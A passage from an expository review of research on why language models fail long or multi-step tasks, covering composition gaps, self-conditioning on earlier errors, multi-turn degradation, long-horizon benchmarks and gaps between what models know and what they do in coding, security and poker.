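Giving a model part of the solution can show where in a series of steps it fails. In *STaD*, An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) had a larger model divide problems into steps and solve each one. When a smaller model failed a problem, they gave it a version with the first step already solved, then one with the first two solved, and so on. They recorded how many solved steps the model needed to reach the right answer. The six models tested had between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the problems covered school arithmetic, harder mathematics and calculations with times and dates.

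Models with similar scores needed different help. On one type of time problem, which required converting units and adding durations, Qwen2.5-7B solved 67% without hints, while Llama 3.2 3B failed on 59% even when given every step but the last. Across the date and time problems, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 22% of cases when given the overlap between time periods, and in 44% when also given the next step, the count of available slots. An and colleagues conclude that skills present in isolation often fail in context.

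Their separate tests of each skill support this only in part. Accuracy on arithmetic with durations, one of the skills that reportedly fail in context, was between 42% and 71% even in isolation. Accuracy on reading dates written in ordinary language was no higher than 35%. A model with such scores will fail most problems that need several of these skills, even if it has no special difficulty combining them. Trouble with formatting may also explain the unsolvable problems of Llama 3.2 3B. Those problems end with writing the answer in JSON, a strict format for structured data, which the model managed only 38% of the time in isolation. The hints never covered this last step, and An and colleagues mention this omission as a possible reason for the remaining failures.

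### The OracleLadder experiments

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, September 2026) combines separate tests of each step with graded help on the whole problem. Its method, OracleLadder, uses competition-style mathematics. GPT-5.4 read each problem and its reference solution and wrote a roadmap of intermediate goals, called milestones, with an answer for each. Software checked all answers from the tested models.

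Each of six models tried every milestone alone eight times. It then tried the whole problem eight times with no help, eight times with the roadmap, and eight times with the roadmap and all the milestone answers. Wang and colleagues counted a composition gap when a model solved each milestone at least once but never solved the whole problem at any level of help. This definition is stricter than earlier ones because the model must fail even when given the milestone answers.

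Wang and colleagues included several controls to test whether longer prompts or general encouragement would help as much as a roadmap. The table gives the results for one version of Qwen3-8B, which they had trained partly on milestones.

| Help with the whole problem | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts, out of 354 | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 10.6% |
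| Roadmap for a different problem | 78 | 7.2% |
| General advice on working in steps | 96 | 9.0% |
| Correct roadmap | 123 | 14.5% |
| Correct roadmap with wrong milestone answers | 119 | 13.7% |
| Correct roadmap with right milestone answers | 140 | 19.5% |

All six models solved more problems with the correct roadmap than with a roadmap for a different problem or with general advice. A correct roadmap also helped Qwen3-8B on 38 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, that it had failed in screening. It solved 17 with the correct roadmap, 5 with a wrong one and 5 with general advice. In a small trial with ten programming problems, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 6.5% of attempts without help, 41% with a plan and 89% with a plan and working code for the parts.

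Composition gaps were the largest category of failure for every model. They covered 33% of problems for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model, 35% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 48% for both Llama 3.3 70B and the original Qwen3-8B. Some of these were grading errors, such as a correct answer in a form the checking software could not read. When Wang and colleagues removed the cases that GPT-5.5 flagged as grading errors, the range fell to 24–37%. That correction is rough, because on 74 cases that two of the authors also reviewed, GPT-5.5 flagged only 6 of the 20 they considered grading errors.

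### How lenient scoring can create a gap

OracleLadder counts a milestone as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8), so a model that is often wrong can still get credit. If a model gets each of two steps right 30% of the time, whether it does them alone or together, then combining the steps causes it no difficulty.

| What the model has to do | Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in eight |
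|---|---|---|
| One step alone | 30% | 94% |
| Both steps, tested separately | 9% | 89% |
| Both steps in the same attempt | 9% | 53% |

Multiplying the success rates of the two steps gives the exact success rate on the whole problem when the model gets one attempt, but overestimates it by 36 points when the model gets eight. The chance of solving a given step at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%, and squaring that gives an 89% chance of solving both when they are tested separately. On the whole problem, the model must solve both steps in the same attempt, which has a 9% chance each time, so its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts is only 1 − 0.91^8, or 53%. In 42% of cases, this model would pass both step tests and then fail the whole problem eight times.

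Supplying the milestone answers removes most of this effect, because the model no longer has to get the earlier steps right again and only the remaining work can fail. If the remaining work is another step with a 30% success rate, all eight attempts will fail only 6% of the time. For a problem in OracleLadder's composition category, the model has also failed at two other levels of help, or 24 attempts in all. Lenient scoring of the milestones alone is therefore unlikely to explain a category that contains a third to a half of the problems.

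The work that remains after the supplied answers may be much harder than that, though. Wang and colleagues left the final step of each roadmap out of the milestone tests, because its answer would be practically the answer to the whole problem. A model that gets that step right only 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in 66% of cases, even if it can solve every step they tested.

The models may also have made little use of the milestone answers they received. With wrong answers in place of the right ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 160 problems instead of 163, and gpt-oss-20b solved 187 instead of 194. Wang and colleagues attribute these small drops to the models recovering from wrong answers when they have enough room to reason. A model that works everything out again can still make mistakes in the earlier steps.

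### Roadmaps with missing steps

To find out what the category contained, two of the authors examined 100 problems that the milestone-trained Qwen3-8B had failed at every level of help. They judged that half had a roadmap with a missing step, so even someone with all the milestone answers could not simply derive the solution. Another 26 had faulty reference answers, and only 18 were genuine failures to combine steps. The model had failed 189 of the 354 problems at every level of help, so if the sample is representative, genuine failures make up roughly a tenth of all problems, far below the 47% that this model had in the composition category.

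Even among the 18 problems, the same model solved 11 when the authors gave it fresh attempts. They later gave the 18 problems, with all milestone answers, to two other models and marked the work by hand. A standard version of Qwen3-8B solved 16 at least once, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. Five of the problems turned out to have defective reference answers.

One clear case remained after these checks. Qwen3-8B solved each of the two milestones of an area problem in all eight attempts. When given both answers, it reported an area of 5 or 65/4 every time, but the correct area was 19/4. With the same roadmap and answers, gpt-oss-20b found the correct area in six of eight attempts. So the failure that OracleLadder is designed to detect does exist, but one hand-checked problem cannot show that it is common.

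Whether a problem falls in this category also depends on how finely it is divided. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, wrote new roadmaps for 39 of the problems, with about seven tested milestones each instead of about two. Under the original roadmaps, gpt-oss-20b had a composition gap on 12 of the 39. Under the new ones, it no longer had a gap on any of those 12. In 11 of them, the model still failed the problem at every level of help, but now it also failed at least one milestone. This is partly because passing every milestone gets harder as their number grows, and the new milestones had not gone through the original screening. Still, a coarse roadmap can make a missing skill look like a failure to combine skills.

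### Selecting problems that a model fails

Each of the 354 problems had to look like a composition gap for one model, the original Qwen3-8B, to enter the set, so they are not a random sample of mathematics. Wang and colleagues started with 2,000 problems, for which GPT-5.4 produced 1,024 valid roadmaps. From these, they kept the 731 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed eight times although it had solved every milestone at least once. Of those, 354 had at least two milestones to test.

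Such a filter inflates the share of composition gaps. Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 problems, fails 150 because it lacks a step and fails 50 because it cannot combine the steps. Composition gaps then affect 5% of the problems. If a tester keeps only the problems the model failed, the share rises to 25%. If the tester also requires that the model passed every step, it rises to 100%. A different model will fail the selected problems at a somewhat different rate, but the filter has still removed most of the problems on which combining steps causes no trouble. Wang and colleagues describe their set as a stress test and say that the shares apply only to it.

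Selecting problems that a model failed also picks up some that it failed by bad luck. A model that solves a problem in 10% of its attempts has a 66% chance of failing four times in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight more. Wang and colleagues saw this when they repeated the experiment with MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems. Of the problems they studied, Qwen3-8B had failed 35 in all four screening attempts, but it then solved 16 of these without help.

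That repetition required failure on the whole problem but not success on the milestones, and composition gaps almost disappeared. There were none among the 35 MATH500 problems or the ten programming problems, and one among the 38 AIME problems. The roadmaps for the mathematics problems were longer, and Qwen3-8B solved only 29% of the MATH500 milestones and 38% of the AIME milestones alone, so its failures rarely counted as composition gaps. Stronger models fail few such problems, so there is little to study in any case. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, failed all four screening attempts on only 5 of the 500 MATH500 problems.

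OracleLadder is more convincing as a comparison between kinds of help than as an estimate of how often composition fails. Every condition used the same selected problems, so selection cannot explain why the correct roadmap helped more than a wrong one. AgentCoMa gives a better estimate of the size of the gap, because its questions were not filtered by any model's failures and it scored parts and wholes in the same way. But its questions are artificial, and each contains only one particular mixture of skills.

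### When doing tasks together helps

Combining tasks can also improve performance. Son, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Inference*, built a benchmark of 25 tasks, each with two or three related parts. GPT-4 scored up to 12.4% better when it received all the parts at once than when each part came in its own prompt, and Llama 2 70B scored up to 7.3% better. The researchers had expected the opposite. A later part often contained clues about an earlier one, such as the form its answer should take.

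Li and colleagues found the opposite when they put unrelated questions into one prompt, but unrelated questions offer no such clues. The surrounding task may distract a model, but it may also help the model interpret a step. That could be one reason GPT-4o and the human participants did slightly better on whole AgentCoMa questions than their results on the separate steps would suggest, although chance could also explain both. More help doesn't always improve the result, either. On one programming problem in the OracleLadder trial, Qwen3-8B succeeded in seven of eight attempts when it had only a plan, and in two of eight when it also had correct code for every part.

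## Experiments that lengthen a simple task or change its history

A model may get an easy step right once and still get it wrong the hundredth time. Researchers can study this by having a model repeat the same step many times. Because the step never gets harder, any drop in accuracy must come from something that has built up along the way, such as a longer context or earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues, who derived the horizon length formula, ran an experiment of this kind in 2025.

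### A running sum

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the first four words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the correct totals are 88, 57, −7 and −39. The model is given both the knowledge it needs, in the dictionary, and the plan, in the words, so it only has to carry out the steps.

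Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of having made no mistakes would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

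However, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues did not penalize a model again for an earlier mistake. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. A model that answers 58 instead of 57 after "coach" and then −6 after "doubt" has made one mistake. Because accuracy fell, p^n with p set to first-turn accuracy would have underestimated the failure rate.

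The difficulty was keeping a running total while doing something else. Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two numbers, stayed almost perfect over long runs. When they were given the numbers and had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly, and it declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

### Planting errors in the history

In an ordinary run, the context gets longer and accumulates mistakes at the same time, and either might cause accuracy to fall. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measuring its accuracy at turn 100.

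Suppose a model gets 98% of first turns right. At turn 100, it gets 93% right if all the earlier answers in its context are correct, and 70% if half of them are wrong. The context is equally long in both cases, so the longer history accounts for a loss of 5 points and the errors in it account for another 23.

Both effects appeared in the experiment. Even with a perfect history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1. Larger models lost less accuracy, and those with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect at turn 100. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose, and larger models were not less affected by this. Sinha and colleagues use the term "self-conditioning" for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context already contains its own errors. They suggest that it comes from training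 models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Limiting how many past turns Gemma 3 12B could see improved its results, which is consistent with the old answers doing harm. This remedy suits the running sum because the model needs only the latest total from its history. Asking models to check their previous total was less effective. The checks helped Gemma models at first but filled up their context sooner, and Qwen3 models often made mistakes in the checks.

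Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it, for example when an agent kept repeating a search that had already failed. These judgements are subjective, and an agent may also repeat a failed search because it fails to generate a better option.

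### Does written reasoning remove the effect?

Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less prone to continue a text in the most likely way, and the software removed their reasoning from the context after each turn. The models' reasoning also never referred to their earlier answers, so they may have avoided the effect by ignoring their history. That is only possible when the history contains nothing else they need.

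*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning models a prompt containing one or two wrong solutions to a problem. It told them to check each solution before writing their own, which made the wrong solutions harder to ignore. The experiment used problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The table gives the results for 13 such problems from the 2025 AIME, with 16 attempts at each.

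| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 78% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 52% | 19% | 21% |

Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Cheng and colleagues examined why with the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Each answer can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they could count how many changes turn one answer into another. Answers written after a wrong solution were closer to that solution than answers written without one, because the models had copied part of its structure.

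The effect has shrunk in stronger models, at least in mathematics. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about six points on any of four sets of competition problems. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, so some of that loss may be chance. Other tests have found larger losses. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a wrong answer, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. They report that performance fell by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on programming problems. The model had already failed each programming problem once, so the 40% figure may not hold for easier work.

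Nam and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating the same mistake. In three small open models, going from one repetition to five lowered performance by at least another 14%. Training on conversations with planted mistakes improved results in bad contexts by 43% to 60% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. Sensitivity to past errors therefore seems to depend on training, and newer models may not share it.

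### How many steps fit in one answer

Written reasoning also let models carry out many more steps before replying. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and searched for the longest list the models could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The table shows the results for four commercial models with reasoning, and the error rate each result implies if every step is equally reliable.

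| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 words | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 steps |

These lengths date from 2025, several model generations ago. The task was also unusually convenient, because a list of numbers can be added in any order, while in most long jobs each step depends on the result of the one before.

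### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A few months before the running-sum experiment, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on long, simple tasks. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 four kinds of puzzle, including the Towers of Hanoi, and made each puzzle gradually larger. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were mostly well below their output limits. Giving the models the algorithm for the Towers of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

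*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the tests failed to separate reasoning from writing out a long answer. A solution with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. If a move takes about ten tokens, a solution with 13 disks no longer fits. The limit could explain failures on puzzles that large, but the models began to fail at about eight disks, where the solution has 255 moves and would take only about 2,600 tokens.

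The reply also objected that some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for puzzles with more than three pairs, but that boat cannot get six or more pairs across, so failures on those larger puzzles are not evidence about a model's reasoning. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed even with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

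Sinha and colleagues argue for a third reading, that the models knew what to do but made mistakes while doing it. The models followed the correct plan for many moves before they went wrong, and if they already knew the algorithm, supplying it would change nothing. Accumulated errors alone can also look like a collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. GPT-4.1 mini later solved a puzzle with twenty disks when Meyerson and colleagues asked it for one move at a time and used voting to correct its errors.

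One result does not fit this reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the final peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the solution for ten disks. If each move had the same chance of error, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both puzzles. The model seems to have worked differently on the larger puzzle from the start, perhaps to save space, as the reply suggests, or because it tried to take shortcuts.

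Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "reasoning", which includes following an algorithm for Shojaee and colleagues but not for Sinha and colleagues. In practice, a model that cannot find a plan needs better training or outside help, while one that makes mistakes carrying out a plan it knows can write a short program to produce the moves.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested how this affects models by cutting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one instruction, the user asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one at a time. A model that answers before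 it is told about the melting will say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated the user and selected which piece to reveal next. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations. As a control, they gave the model all the pieces at once as a list, to check whether rewording the instruction had made it harder. The table shows the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the experiment.

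| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a function | 97 | 96 | 68 |
| Querying a database | 97 | 95 | 44 |
| Calling software tools | 98 | 98 | 36 |
| School mathematics | 90 | 89 | 64 |
| Describing a table | 55 | 57 | 46 |
| Summarising documents | 31 | 32 | 25 |

Across all models and tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces arrived separately, but by only 5% when they arrived as a list. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. They wrote longer replies, which tended to contain more assumptions about what the user wanted.

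Laban and colleagues divide the drop into a loss of ability and a rise in unreliability. They ran each conversation ten times and took the 90th percentile of the scores as the model's best-case ability. They measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Best-case ability fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that the models mostly kept their skills but used them less consistently.

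That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because four of the six tasks are scored either 0 or 100. Suppose a model has a 65% chance of success on every instruction. In ten attempts, it will almost always succeed at least twice, which makes its best-case score 100. About 90% of the time, it will also fail at least twice, which makes its worst-case score 0. A lower chance of success therefore appears mainly as unreliability. The split shows that the models could still succeed sometimes, much as a high pass@k score would.

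In a further experiment, closer to a matched comparison, the user repeated all the pieces in one message at the end of the conversation and let the model try again. GPT-4o averaged 77 over four tasks, compared with 91 when it received the same list with no earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini scored 67 instead of 84. The final message contained everything the models needed, so the drops of 14 and 17 points must come from the earlier conversation, which often included the models' own premature answers.

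### The same model in a conversation and alone

Withholding information adds a separate difficulty, because the model must guess or ask. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by ending each conversation, after up to seven related exchanges, with a request that made sense by itself. GPT-4.1 then compared the model's reply with the same model's reply to the request alone and chose the better one. If the conversation made no difference, each kind of reply would be chosen about half the time.

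Nine of the ten models did worse in conversation. GPT-5 Chat's replies in conversation won 40% of comparisons with its single-turn replies, and those from the newer GPT-5.2 won 48%. The conversations contained at most about 4,700 tokens, so length probably wasn't the cause. But GPT-4, a model from 2023, had written all the earlier replies, and stronger models may have continued in its style. Also, a judge's preference for one reply doesn't mean that the other contained an error.

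In *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user asked for a website over ten turns, and an automated browser tested whether the finished site had each requested feature. For comparison, each model also received all ten requests at once. Of the 20 models, 13 did worse over ten turns and 7 did better. Claude Sonnet 4's pass rate fell from 78% with all the requests at once to 46% over ten turns, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 57% to 75%.

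Claude Sonnet 4's drop was partly due to overwriting its earlier work. By the end, 23% of the features that had worked when it built them no longer did, compared with 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were evidently able to build these features, but later work broke them. Wu and colleagues reduced such losses to almost zero by having an agent test the site against all past requests after each turn. Working in steps also lets a model focus on one request at a time, which may explain the improvements.

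### Many steps or a long context?

Long jobs usually have both more steps and more text than short ones. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026), Mittal tried to separate the effects of the two by testing nine older models. The models had to keep track of account balances, follow a variable through a series of changes, or edit a string of characters. Mittal gave them the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, and all in a single prompt.

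With the full history, the odds of success fell by about 36% each time the number of operations doubled. They fell by half with the shortened history and by about a third in the single prompt. Because shortening the context made the decline steeper, Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

The experiment does not quite support this, because shortening the history also removed the models' record of their own work. Any benefit of a shorter text may have been smaller than the harm from the missing record. That could explain why Sinha and colleagues found the opposite in a task where the models needed only the latest total. The single-prompt test is inconclusive too, because a prompt with more operations is also longer. A better test would keep the operations the same and add text the model does not need.

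*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang et al., 2026) kept the total length roughly the same and changed how the text was divided. Models answered questions about the log of an agent trying to identify a hidden item from clues. One version of each log had hundreds of short turns, and the other had fewer turns with long lists of search results. Questions about the clues were easier in the version with fewer turns, where the models had fewer changes to follow, but questions about the search results were easier in the version with short turns, where each result was easier to scan. Token count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a context is to use.

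Length mattered within each version. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell considerably beyond 256,000 tokens. At a million tokens, GPT-4.1 scored below 30 and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40. The newer Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 even at two million. Some of this decline reflects harder questions, because counting how often something occurs takes more work in a longer log. Adding an external memory system to a Qwen3 model generally made it perform worse. These systems store summaries or selected passages, which can omit necessary information when every clue in a puzzle matters.

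### Longer jobs in late 2026

Leading models still do worse on longer jobs. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a model writes code for a 3D scene in which each mechanical event must trigger the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step chains was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, an OpenAI harness, so part of the drop depends on the software around the model. However, the benchmark groups existing tasks by length instead of lengthening one task, so the longer chains may also contain harder steps.

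Comparisons based on the number of steps an agent actually took are even harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. Long runs will then have a higher failure rate partly because earlier failures added steps.

Another November 2026 benchmark divides command-line work into segments that can be checked. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%, so after six segments, 47% of Sonnet's runs and 16% of GLM's had no failures. These rates come from uninterrupted runs, so they don't show whether a segment would have been easier from a fresh start.

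Shortening a task can also test whether length is the problem. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents manage the finances of a simulated business for 500 days. When the researchers cut this to 50 days, every model they tested still ended with less cash than it started with. The agents evidently had difficulties that did not come from length, although 50 days may be too short for early spending to pay off.

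*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for a specific effect of length. In it, agents investigate simulated scientific questions with a limited budget for experiments. A strong model solved seven or eight of eight single questions with hidden complications. In campaigns of eight linked stages, it succeeded in 8 of 14, while a reference solver succeeded in 13. In still longer campaigns, the agents could see only recent results and had to record earlier ones in a notebook. In 29 of the 32 failed runs, the agent left part of the notebook empty. In the other three, it filled in the notebook only after turn 51, when the readings it needed were no longer in its context. An isolated probe that supplied those readings would have tested whether the model could interpret them, but not whether it would write them down in time.

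## Experiments that compare what models know when asked with what they do

Researchers use the term "knowing-doing gap" for the difference between what a model states correctly when asked and what it does when it acts. For example, an agent that sorts tools correctly when asked may not sort them unprompted while organizing a cabinet.

Measuring the gap requires testing the same knowledge twice, with a direct question and with a task that requires the knowledge but doesn't mention it. Programming is a good first example because software can check the results of both tests.

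### Repairing a defect and avoiding it

Programmers often have to foresee problems that nobody listed in the request. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coding agents do this, using 212 pairs of real changes to open-source software. In each pair, the first change did its job but introduced a defect, which the later change repaired. In one case, a contributor changed how Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, recognises self-contained Python installations. Reviewers approved the change, but 23 days later users reported that it failed with conda, a popular package manager, because conda did not create the file that the new code looked for.

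The agents received the task behind the first change, with no mention of a defect, and the researchers checked their work with the tests from both changes. In a separate condition, five of the models were given a description of the defect and the code that contained it, and were asked to repair it. On average, these five repaired 91.23% of the defects. When the defect wasn't mentioned, they solved the original task and avoided the defect in 19.91% of cases.

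These averages are not strictly comparable, because the second also requires success on the original task. The five models solved about 75% of the original tasks, and about 27% of those solutions were free of the later defect. The extra requirement therefore accounts for only about 7 of the 71 percentage points between the averages.

The choice of defects matters more, because human developers and reviewers had missed every one of them, so the people who made the original changes would score zero. The benchmark therefore cannot show that agents foresee fewer problems than people do, or how often agents' code is defective in general. It does show that the ability to repair a defect is weak evidence of the ability to avoid it. Most of the repairs were expected to take less than 15 minutes. One defect arose because a program read the output of a Python generator twice, although a generator yields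 its values only once. The repair took a single line, but none of the eleven models in the main experiment avoided the defect.

Patel and colleagues then tried two general reminders on three models. One was to consider edge cases and details that the request might not state. The other was to review the finished work and repair any problems found. The table shows the share of cases in which each model handled the defect. In every column except the last, the model also had to succeed at the original task.

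| Model | No reminder | Consider edge cases | Review finished work | Defect described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 32% | 24% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 33% | 36% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 14% | 18% | 86% |

Neither reminder closed as much as a fifth of the gap for any model, and both had drawbacks. Reviewing its work lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success on the original tasks from 84% to 70%. In a case from aiohttp, a library for web connections, Claude Opus 5 avoided the later defect after the reminder about edge cases, but it failed the tests for the original task because it also tidied up other code.

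Agents find few defects even when searching for them is the whole task. Patel and colleagues cite two other 2026 benchmarks, Active-SWE and SWE-Sweep, in which agents look for bugs in a codebase without a bug report. The best success rates were 20.0% on Active-SWE and 9.5% on SWE-Sweep. Finding defects like these seems to be harder than remembering to look for them.

### Reviewing one's own vulnerable code

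Security flaws are a narrower target because a reviewer knows roughly what to look for. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked models to write short programs for security-sensitive tasks, then used Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, to search for inputs that would trigger a fault.

A typical flaw occurs when a program reserves memory for a list of n whole numbers at four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap round to zero at 2^32. If n is 2^30 + 1, the program needs 2^32 + 4 bytes but requests only 4, and then writes more than a billion numbers into space reserved for one. A safe program checks the size of n before requesting the memory.

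Blain and Noiseux returned 89 programs with proven flaws to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models flagged 70 (78.7%). Mistral Large flagged all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o flagged 12 of its 18. The researchers conclude that the models know about these flaws but do not use that knowledge when they write code.

However, the models did not review any safe programs, so their false alarm rate is unknown. A model that flagged every program would score 100%. For example, two models could each review 1,000 programs, of which 100 have a flaw.

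| Model | Flawed programs flagged | Safe programs flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can tell flawed code from safe code | 79 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |
| Flags most code it sees | 79 of 100 | 630 of 900 | 11% |

Both models would score 79% on a test containing only flawed programs, but the second has little knowledge it could have used while writing. The proof also lets n take any value, so it counts a program as flawed even if the surrounding software would never supply an n large enough to expose the flaw. A reviewer may have a good reason to pass such a program.

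Explicitly reminding the models to follow good security practice and guard against this kind of overflow reduced the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and hardly changed the rate for memory allocation. If the models could already avoid the flaw and only needed prompting, the reminder should have helped more. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

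Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested models' security knowledge with a quiz of 6,382 fixed-answer questions, generated from 456 published rules for secure programming. Average scores were above 86% for every model and set of rules. The same models then wrote programs that had to work and resist real attacks. Their success rates were 47.9 percentage points below their quiz scores for single functions and 72.9 points below for whole web applications.

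Subtracting these percentages exaggerates the gap between knowledge and action, because a quiz answer can be a lucky guess and a web application can fail for reasons unrelated to security. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini wrote working and secure functions in 60.5% of cases by itself, but in 91.6% when it ran in a harness that gave it files and a command line. The higher figure is within the range of the quiz scores, although the harness added no information about security.

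Some of the failures also revealed gaps in knowledge that the quiz had not detected. In one task, a model had to stop attackers from inserting line breaks into a web response header. It followed the rule to validate input, but only checked that the text was valid UTF-8, a standard way of encoding characters. Line breaks are valid UTF-8, so the attack still worked. The model could recognise the general rule and apply it in the right place, but did not work out what the check had to exclude.

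### Stating a rule and choosing against it

Experiments can also use a model's written reasoning as the record of what it knows. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play Texas Hold'em poker and, before each move, write their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, the rule for choosing, and their decision. The pot odds are the amount a player must add to stay in, divided by the size of the pot once that amount is added. The rule is to fold if the chance of winning is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than five percentage points above them, and otherwise call (match the bet).

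In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the pot odds at 16.7%. It restated the rule, which required a raise, and then called because its hand was "marginal". It broke its stated rule in this way in 11.3% of decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3.1%. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's mistakes, 99.5% were too cautious, whereas poor arithmetic would produce mistakes in both directions. In a further trial, an instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate of these violations from 13.9% to 6.8%.

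The experiment is less clear evidence that the model was ignoring something it knew. Wang's prompt supplied the rule and told the model to write it down, so repeating it didn't show that the model agreed with it. The rule is also a crude guide to poker. For example, it ignores a player's position at the table, and a sensible player might well call with a weak hand when the rule requires a raise. The experiment clearly shows that the model failed to follow an instruction, and it may also show a general tendency towards caution.

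The models nearly always carried out the decisions they stated. Their actual moves differed from those decisions in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang also tried to extract Claude Haiku 4.5's decisions from its free-form reasoning, using software that searched for phrases such as "should raise". This method gave a mismatch rate of 26.4%, mostly because the reasoning included several options and the software picked the wrong one. Errors in extracting a model's decisions can therefore produce a large apparent knowing-doing gap where there is almost none.

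### Diagnosing a problem and responding to it

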